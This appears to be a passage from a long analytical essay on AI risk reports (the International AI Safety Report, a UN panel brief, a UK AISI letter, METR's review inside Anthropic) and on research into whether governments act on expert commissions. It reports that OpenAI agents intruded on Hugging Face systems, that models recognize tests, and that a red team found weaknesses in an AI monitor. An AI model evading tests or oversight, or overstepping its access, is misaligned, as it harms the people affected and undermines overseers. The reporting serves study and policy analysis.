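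The International AI Safety Report also makes no policy recommendations. Eisenhower could accept the Gaither panel's warning about the bombers and reject its proposal for shelters, but this report proposes nothing for a government to reject. Governments can therefore support it more easily, but its influence on any decision is harder to trace.

### What the second edition found

Bengio and colleagues built the report around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

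Their main findings in February 2026 were these:

- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.
- Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.
- Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
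- Criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in real cyberattacks.
- Models had become better at telling a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.
- Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, but most such measures were voluntary.

The findings on capabilities went out of date within months. By December, AI was solving mathematical research problems that had been open for decades, and it often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio and colleagues had also described three paths to 2030, in which progress slowed, continued at its recent pace or accelerated dramatically because AI was speeding up AI research. There were signs of the third path by November, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that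 tests advanced models.

The findings about risk have held up better. Anthropic's Mythos model made the warning about cyberattacks look understated, and nobody has found a way to stop models from recognizing tests.

### The United States declines to sign

The first edition named the US Department of Commerce among its supporters. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that American officials had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. That edition lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers.

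The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision, so any explanation is an inference. Officials may have disliked the content. They may also have been avoiding international commitments in general, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

If the second explanation is plausible, the refusal is weak evidence for the first. Suppose an administration would refuse to sign 80 percent of such documents when it agreed with them and 95 percent when it didn't. A reader who thought there was a 50 percent chance that American officials rejected the findings should raise that estimate only to 54 percent after learning of the refusal.

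Having many sponsors helped the International AI Safety Report come out on schedule without the United States. The report could also use published research without American permission. By contrast, when one Pentagon office dropped JASON in 2019, another agency and then Congress had to rescue the group.

A list of supporting governments also lets readers see when one refuses. The State Department could leave people guessing about the Gladstone report by saying almost nothing, but a country that drops off a list between editions has to expect questions. Still, the remaining governments can't make up for the absence of the United States, because none of them has as much authority over the American companies that build most of the leading models.

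### The UN panel and its first brief

The UN General Assembly created a separate panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its forty members the following February from a list drawn up by the secretary-general. The members serve as individuals and are supposed to summarize evidence without prescribing policy. The United States voted against the appointments and argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate, which fits the idea that it objected to international oversight more than to any one report.

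Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two assessments is less reassuring than it would be if the groups were unconnected.

The panel's first brief, issued in September 2026, concerned an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI reached the internet and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel treated the incident mainly as evidence of misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend. It recommended several layers of protection because no single one works perfectly. It also discussed the possibility of people losing control of AI altogether, but wrote that there was "no reliable estimate" of how likely this was.

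Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accused the panel of blaming the model and neglecting the company. They argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that agents will take harmful shortcuts if a developer gives them a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They wanted the panel to put more weight on legal liability, and worried that its account made ordinary failures of testing and security look like a technical mystery.

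The critics also objected to the panel's description of agents as having "willingly" risked their reward for the benefit of the group. The panel had based this description partly on text the agents produced while working. The critics argued that such text shows what output is plausible given a model's training and instructions, and does not reveal a motive.

This is a good objection to the language, and the panel had partly anticipated it. It explained that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behavior, which followed from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. It also discussed liability, but noted that courts would struggle to decide what had caused the harm and what counted as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one firm to pay. The critics are probably right that the panel gave more space to the model than to the company,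 though it did not ignore the company.

The two explanations are also more compatible than the critics suggest. Agents that reach a goal in a way their developer did not want are a standard example of misalignment, and the developer can still be responsible for releasing them. A court could hold OpenAI liable without knowing why the agents behaved as they did, but engineers need to know the cause to prevent a repeat.

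Another dispute concerned the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in *Byline Times* four days after the date on the brief, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the newspaper, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

Such ties are a reason to check the panel's work, though they don't show which way it would be biased. An investor in an AI company would gain from a brief that was lenient toward the company, while a donor who fears AI might welcome an alarming one. Tucker and colleagues complained of both leniency and alarmism. As with Team B, readers would have to examine the arguments to find out whether the panel's membership distorted its conclusions.

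### A letter from inside the government

On November 29, 2026, the directors of the British government's AI Security Institute sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a similar warning about growing risks, the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Companies were increasingly using AI to develop their next models, and the directors thought "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months.

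The directors told him that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also cited the companies' own figures, including OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' work in September was worth roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. They concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but they were "highly uncertain" about this and gave no probability.

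Burnham read the conclusion, including the uncertainty, to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He then went further than his advisers' wording, saying that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, but added that it was not "all doom".

He had the letter published that afternoon. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he announced alongside it a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and a plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". Under the compact, people would keep control of AI, developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts would check how developers managed those risks.

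Few of the outside reports from earlier decades got such a quick response, but one day is too little time to have drawn up these plans in response to the letter. Burnham had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on November 28, the day before the letter's date. His staff had probably been preparing the announcement, and the letter gave him an expert authority to quote. The institute clearly influenced how he explained the policy, and it may have influenced the policy itself through earlier conversations.

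Officials have better access to ministers than consultants do, but a minister decides whether anyone else reads the officials' advice. If Burnham had disagreed with the letter, he could have left it unpublished without having to disown it, because nobody outside government would have known it existed. The letters that governments publish are therefore a biased sample of the advice they receive.

Parliament has less access. In September 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament complained that it had asked to meet the institute in July and waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then offered a date when members would be away.

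### METR inside Anthropic

Governments and their advisers depend heavily on what AI companies choose to disclose, so the most detailed outside assessment of 2026 took place inside a company. METR kept a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12 to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

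Anthropic did not pay METR, so it was not a sponsor in the ordinary sense. It did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data, and it provided access that METR could not have obtained elsewhere.

METR compared the company's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. It mainly used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests, then checked how much the result depended on METR's choices.

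| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

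METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but considered this share very uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic is improving its models at twice the earlier pace, it would be improving them at 1.2 times that pace without AI. METR's overall judgment covered only well-specified tasks. A summary of an Associated Press story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), omitted the limit to well-specified tasks and described a finding that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

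Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a more alarming conclusion. METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and he wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. A doubling over one year is a short record to extrapolate from, particularly when reasonable analyses of the same data range from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace.

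### The company's own risk report

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about the same subject. It had criticized the February 2026 edition of the company's reports on the risks of its models. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the sample, questions and framing made the results nearly useless for judging the overall risk. Much of the other evidence was unpublished, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

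For the August edition, Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

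The public statement was true of that indicator, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It is unclear what Anthropic gained from the narrower wording. By September its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and a higher figure would have helped his case, but it would also have raised the question of whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

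On November 10, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work may have played a part, but the company gave a different reason from METR's.

### When the assessed party holds the evidence

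Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers".

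That is a reasonable concern, because a method that speeds up AI research could be dangerous in a competitor's hands. The method would also be commercially valuable, so the redaction protects the company's profits as well as the public, and outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more. METR published a table describing important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to weigh it.

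Readers of the Gaither report would have had a similar problem, since some panel members relied on intelligence they could not describe. But the government that held that intelligence was judging the Soviet Union as well as itself, while Anthropic holds the evidence about its own conduct.

A government can withhold an entire report, but Anthropic had no right to suppress METR's main conclusions. If Anthropic later disputed them, METR could not defend itself by publishing the evidence behind them. Anthropic could also refuse access next time, which would end this kind of assessment more surely than cancelling a payment would.

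METR can dispute the company's claims in turn, as it did when it found the February report unconvincing. Lewis's group did the same with the Reactor Safety Study, but a regulator had appointed that group and had to respond to it. METR has no such authority, and a company can publish a risk report without asking METR to review it.

Redaction is also easier to detect than selective disclosure. If a company has ten indicators of its progress and shows an evaluator only the seven least alarming, the evaluator may reach an honest but wrong conclusion even though nothing was redacted. Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data make this harder, but after reviewing another Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that was trying to game them.

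More than one company now admits evaluators. In October 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, reported that they had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. Such visits still depend on the company's consent. Burnham, too, could only ask companies to be transparent and offer them his institute's help. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would give evaluators a legal right to enter. They could then see the evidence without the company's consent, even if the public still could not.

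## What research on commissions finds about influence

A legal right to enter AI companies would give evaluators better evidence, but nobody would have to act on their reports. Single cases are a poor guide to how often governments act on outside advice, because historians tend to choose dramatic ones. Some political scientists have therefore counted how often it happens, mostly using American national security commissions.

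### Fifty-one commissions

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, identifies 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and the end of 2006. He counts any temporary advisory panel that Congress or the executive branch sets up, as long as it has more than one member, at least one of them works outside the government, and it must deliver its final report within four years. Because he included every panel that fit, his sample does not depend on which ones people remember.

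The definition excludes most of the reports that governments disowned. RAND and Gladstone were contractors, JASON is a standing group, and the Gaither panel and Team B came too early. The Rumsfeld and Hart-Rudman commissions fit the definition.

Tama measured commissions' influence in two ways, which he discusses with Holsti, Dahl and colleagues in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (2012). He checked whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median rating was 2.95, with the 9/11 Commission highest at 4.61 and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces lowest at 1.33.

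He expected commissions to have more impact if they followed a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch created them, and if they had a narrow mandate. His statistical tests largely supported all three. *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, gives some of his figures. Commissions that the executive branch created in response to a crisis had about half of their recommendations implemented, compared with about 31 percent fully adopted for commissions without a crisis. These figures do not isolate the effect of a crisis, because the groups also differ in who created them.

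Tama's explanation is that a crisis briefly makes existing policy unpopular, and the executive branch can appoint a panel before that period ends. Congress takes longer and tends to appoint more divided panels. Yet Congress created 29 of the 45 national security panels set up between 1993 and 2011, according to *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama 2011). A narrow mandate helps because members can agree more easily and then campaign for a few clear proposals.

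More than two-thirds of the commissions issued unanimous reports. Tama thinks politicians take unanimity as a sign that a proposal is sound and safe to support. When only 11 of the 18 members of a 2010 commission on the federal debt approved its plan, the plan stalled. But most commissions are unanimous, including many that fail, so unanimity can't explain much of the difference in their influence. A panel may also be unanimous because it has left out anything controversial.

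In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, a chapter of his book, Tama tested whether panels with more expertise have more impact. He concluded that most commissions instead owe their influence to political credibility, which comes from members of high standing in both parties.

These are tendencies, and the highest-scoring commission broke two of them, since Congress created the 9/11 Commission and gave it a broad mandate.

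The scores are rough. Loch Johnson, who worked on a 1996 commission on intelligence, objected that it scored lower (2.78) than a 2000 commission on terrorism (3.08), although the government had adopted none of the terrorism commission's main proposals in the following year and a half. The number of interviews per commission ranged from two to twenty, with a median of six. If six people rated each of two equally influential commissions, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 0.58, nearly twice the gap Johnson complained about. Tama replied that officials' ratings capture less visible changes that a count of adopted proposals would miss. That is a reason to use both measures, but people who spent a year on a commission may also overrate it.

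A harder problem is that a crisis might cause both the commission and the reform. Tama addressed this with case studies. In 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, mainly to relieve political pressure after inspectors found no such weapons in Iraq. Few people expected much from it. The commission proposed a national security service inside the FBI and a new national security division in the Justice Department. The White House had not considered changes on that scale, and the FBI's director opposed the new service, but Bush ordered both. A Justice Department official told Tama that the reforms "wouldn't have happened but for the commission".

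The 9/11 Commission's effect is harder to isolate. Dahl (2020), in *Too Soon for a Coronavirus Commission*, notes that its proposals for reorganizing intelligence succeeded only with help from other factors, including the resignation of the CIA's director and pressure from victims' families. Dahl also argues against rushing, noting that seven of the eight early inquiries into Pearl Harbor began during the war and contributed little to understanding what had happened. If he and Tama are both right, a commission that reports quickly is more likely to change policy but less likely to understand the disaster.

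### Damage control

Kenneth Kitts, another political scientist, is more skeptical about why presidents appoint commissions. In *Presidential Commissions and National Security* (2005), he examined five panels, from the inquiry into Pearl Harbor to the 9/11 Commission, and concluded that presidents use them to deflect criticism and keep control of policy, though some panels embarrass the president with a damning report. In a review titled *Commission the Truth*, Holland accepts much of this but complains that Kitts takes congressional investigations at face value when they are just as self-interested.

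Kitts and Tama disagree less than they seem to, because Kitts mainly explains why presidents create commissions and Tama mainly measures what happens afterward. Bush's weapons commission began as damage control but still caused reforms. Tama found that commissions formed to deflect pressure tend to bring about more change than those formed to advance a policy, because that pressure also makes change possible.

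Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence agencies, argued in a 2004 article, *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes*, that presidential commissions do different jobs. She divided them into three types:

- agenda commissions, which build public support for something the president wants
- information commissions, which give officials new facts or ideas
- political constellation commissions, which bring rival politicians and interests to a compromise

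Tama also uses the term "agenda commission", but for any panel formed without a crisis. Zegart's typology suggests that counting adopted proposals understates some panels' influence. An information commission can succeed by persuading a president to leave a policy alone, which would look like no influence in such a count.

A president may also want outside advisers because he distrusts an agency's career staff. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020) finds that administrations rely more on advisory committees at agencies whose career staff disagree with them. Democratic administrations use these committees more at agencies like the Pentagon, and Republican administrations use them more at agencies like the Environmental Protection Agency. Sponsors who choose advisers for this reason will probably disown few of their reports.

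### Why the counts differ

Zegart (2007) found much less influence than Tama did. She tracked 340 recommendations for intelligence reform from twelve studies published between 1991 and 2001. Of these, 268 produced no action and only 35 were fully implemented. An older study by Thomas Wolanin, which Tama summarizes, found that about half of 99 commissions led to action on an important recommendation.

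Some of this disagreement comes from what each scholar counted. Wolanin counted commissions with at least one success, while Zegart counted recommendations. If a commission makes ten recommendations and each independently has a 10 percent chance, the chance that the government adopts at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

Most commissions could have a success even if governments ignored 90 percent of their advice. Tama adds that Zegart counted a reform only if it was carried out, while he counted any that was adopted, and that most of her studies appeared in a decade without a major crisis.

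Neither count measures whether the advice was good. Tama counts a commission as influential even if its reform later does harm. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, a critique of Zegart's work, disputes her assumption that the agencies needed reorganizing and argues that they had given accurate strategic warning of terrorism before September 11. If so, officials may have been right to ignore some of those 340 recommendations.

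Newer data are scarce. Tama's *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013) extended his data by about two years. The best recent evidence concerns a single panel, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which in March 2020 proposed 82 measures against cyberattacks. Congress created it, no particular crisis prompted it, and its mandate was broad, so Tama's three conditions would predict little impact. But within two years the government had at least partly implemented 58 percent of its proposals. The commission had written 54 of the 82 proposals as draft laws, and its members included legislators who could add them to the annual defense bill.

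Some of the gains did not last. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) puts the share of recommendations fully implemented at 35 percent, down from 48 percent a year earlier, and attributes the drop partly to staff and budget cuts. A study using Tama's two-year limit would have counted the early gains but not the later decline.

FDD houses the commission's successor, so it is evaluating its own side's work, and its figures depend on what it counts as implemented. Its October 9 memo puts the implemented share at three-quarters. In its annual report, published thirteen days later, the share is 69 percent only when proposals "nearing implementation" are included.

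### Three ways to use a report

All these counts measure how often decisions match a recommendation, but research can affect policy in other ways. The sociologist Carol Weiss described several in a 1979 essay, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, and three of them matter most here.

In direct use, an official facing a decision consults the research and acts on it. This is the easiest kind of use to detect. The proposal should appear in the report before it appears in the government's plans, and the officials should be able to say what they would have done without it. The reorganization of the FBI meets both conditions.

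Direct use can also come later, from someone other than the sponsor. In 2006 the Iraq Study Group, a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats, proposed a gradual withdrawal of American troops from Iraq. Bush rejected its main proposals. Senior officials in Barack Obama's presidential campaign later told Tama that they had deliberately based Obama's Iraq plan on the report. Glenn Hastedt, one of Tama's reviewers, thought Tama was stretching the idea of influence, but the officials' testimony is evidence that the plan drew on the report rather than merely resembling it.

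Weiss called it political use when people who have already made up their minds cite research to support their position. To detect it, a historian looks for evidence that the decision came before the report, or that an official would have done the same thing whatever the report concluded. President Ronald Reagan wanted to deploy the MX missile before he appointed a commission on it in 1983, and he used its report to win over Congress. The report did not change his mind, but he might have lost the vote without it.

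Weiss thought the most common effect of research was "enlightenment", a slow change in how people think about a problem. Ideas from many studies spread through conversations, news stories and training until officials take them for granted. She later interviewed 155 officials working on mental health. Many said they used research but could not name a study or a decision it had affected.

Enlightenment is hard to prove because it leaves no dated decision to examine. Officials forget where they found an idea, and several reports often contain the same one. Most of Zegart's twelve studies, for example, reached similar conclusions. Events also change officials' minds, and researchers can rarely find a comparable group who lived through the same events without the report.

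A historian can look for a report's influence by following a new term or an unusual number from it into speeches and memos. Tama credits the Hart-Rudman Commission as one of the first to use "homeland security" in American politics. But a term can spread without changing anyone's view. An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could give a report to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials and compare the two halves' opinions a year later, though the officials would probably discuss the report with one another.

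Enlightenment is a convenient claim for anyone whose report was ignored, because it is so hard to rule out. High sales don't show that a report had this effect. A 1968 report by a commission that President Lyndon Johnson had appointed blamed white racism for riots in American cities and sold more than two million copies. It embarrassed Johnson, and Tama found no significant change in policy.

### Which rejected warnings people remember

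Memory distorts judgments about accuracy as well as influence. Suppose sponsors reject 60 alarming reports from outsiders, 12 of which are correct. Years later, people remember 9 of the correct warnings, because disasters followed, but only 6 of the 48 mistaken ones. Most of the rejected warnings they remember were therefore correct, although only a fifth of all the rejected warnings were.

| Group of reports | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
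|---|---|---|---|
| All alarming reports | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Accepted by the sponsor | 18 | 22 | 45% |
| Rejected by the sponsor | 12 | 48 | 20% |
| Rejected and remembered | 9 | 6 | 60% |

Four out of five rejected warnings were wrong. The sponsors judged fairly well, since the reports they accepted were more than twice as likely to be correct as the ones they rejected. Someone who studied only the remembered cases would conclude that rejected warnings are usually right and that the sponsors were foolish.

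The bias can also make warnings look less accurate than they were. If people remember half of the mistaken warnings, as jokes about false alarms, and only a quarter of the correct ones, they remember 24 mistaken warnings and 3 correct ones, so 11 percent appear to have been correct.

Correcting the bias requires knowing how likely wrong reports are to be remembered compared with correct ones. In the first version, the odds that a remembered report was correct are 9 to 6, or 1.5. Multiplying by the ratio of the two chances, 0.125/0.75, gives odds of 0.25, which match the true share of 20 percent. Nobody knows this ratio for real reports. Someone could avoid the problem by listing every threat assessment a government ordered over some period, as Tama did with commissions, and checking the accuracy of each one. Secret and unpublished reports would make such a list incomplete.

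### Do the lessons apply to AI?

People on several sides of the AI debate cite past false alarms. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* called fear of AI a moral panic like those over earlier technologies, and argued that some people warning about AI would profit from regulation. Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, replied to such arguments in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He argued that past mistaken fears cannot refute a new one, because other fears came true.

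Alexander is right that a list of false alarms is useful only if it is a fair sample of warnings, and people usually choose the examples to make a point. Andreessen's argument about motives justifies scrutiny, but it can't show who is right. During the missile gap, the best and the worst forecasts both came from armed services with money at stake.

The closest published comparison with the Cold War concerns claims of an arms race. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recalled that Americans had wrongly believed they were racing Germany to the atomic bomb and then trailing the Soviet Union in missiles, and urged similar caution about races in AI. The missile gap is a good parallel for a claim that a rival country is about to pull ahead, but a weaker one for a claim that AI could escape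 human control, which usually leads to advice to slow down.

Forecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that human extinction by AI has no suitable set of past events. They were criticizing confident forecasts of doom, but the same objection applies to anyone who uses Cold War mistakes to estimate how often AI warnings will be wrong.

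Evidence about AI is also easier to get in one respect. A researcher can run an AI model thousands of times and change one condition at a time, while Team B had to infer from manuals and shelters what Soviet leaders wanted. Such tests should make some exaggeration easier to expose, as satellite photographs did with the missile gap. But failing to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one, particularly now that models can often recognize tests. The most serious warnings are also about models that do not exist yet, which nobody can test.

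AI developers hold much of the evidence. Moscow exaggerated how many missiles it had and hid the real number. An AI company may exaggerate its models' abilities to attract investors and understate their dangers to avoid regulation, so outsiders can't correct its statements by always adjusting in the same direction. Unlike the Soviet Union, though, the company is subject to laws that could force it to open its files.

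The findings on influence probably apply to AI risk reports better than any base rate for accuracy does. Congress's renewed interest in AI laws after Anthropic announced its Mythos model fits Tama's finding about crises, although one case can't confirm it. His advice on speed matters even more for AI. The Solarium Commission's executive director complained that many commissions spend 12 to 18 months on setup that should take two. An AI commission that did so could have its technical findings overtaken before its first serious discussion. AI's pace also has an advantage, because events can quickly test a forecast about next year's models, whereas Podvig's study of the Soviet records appeared 32 years after Team B's report.
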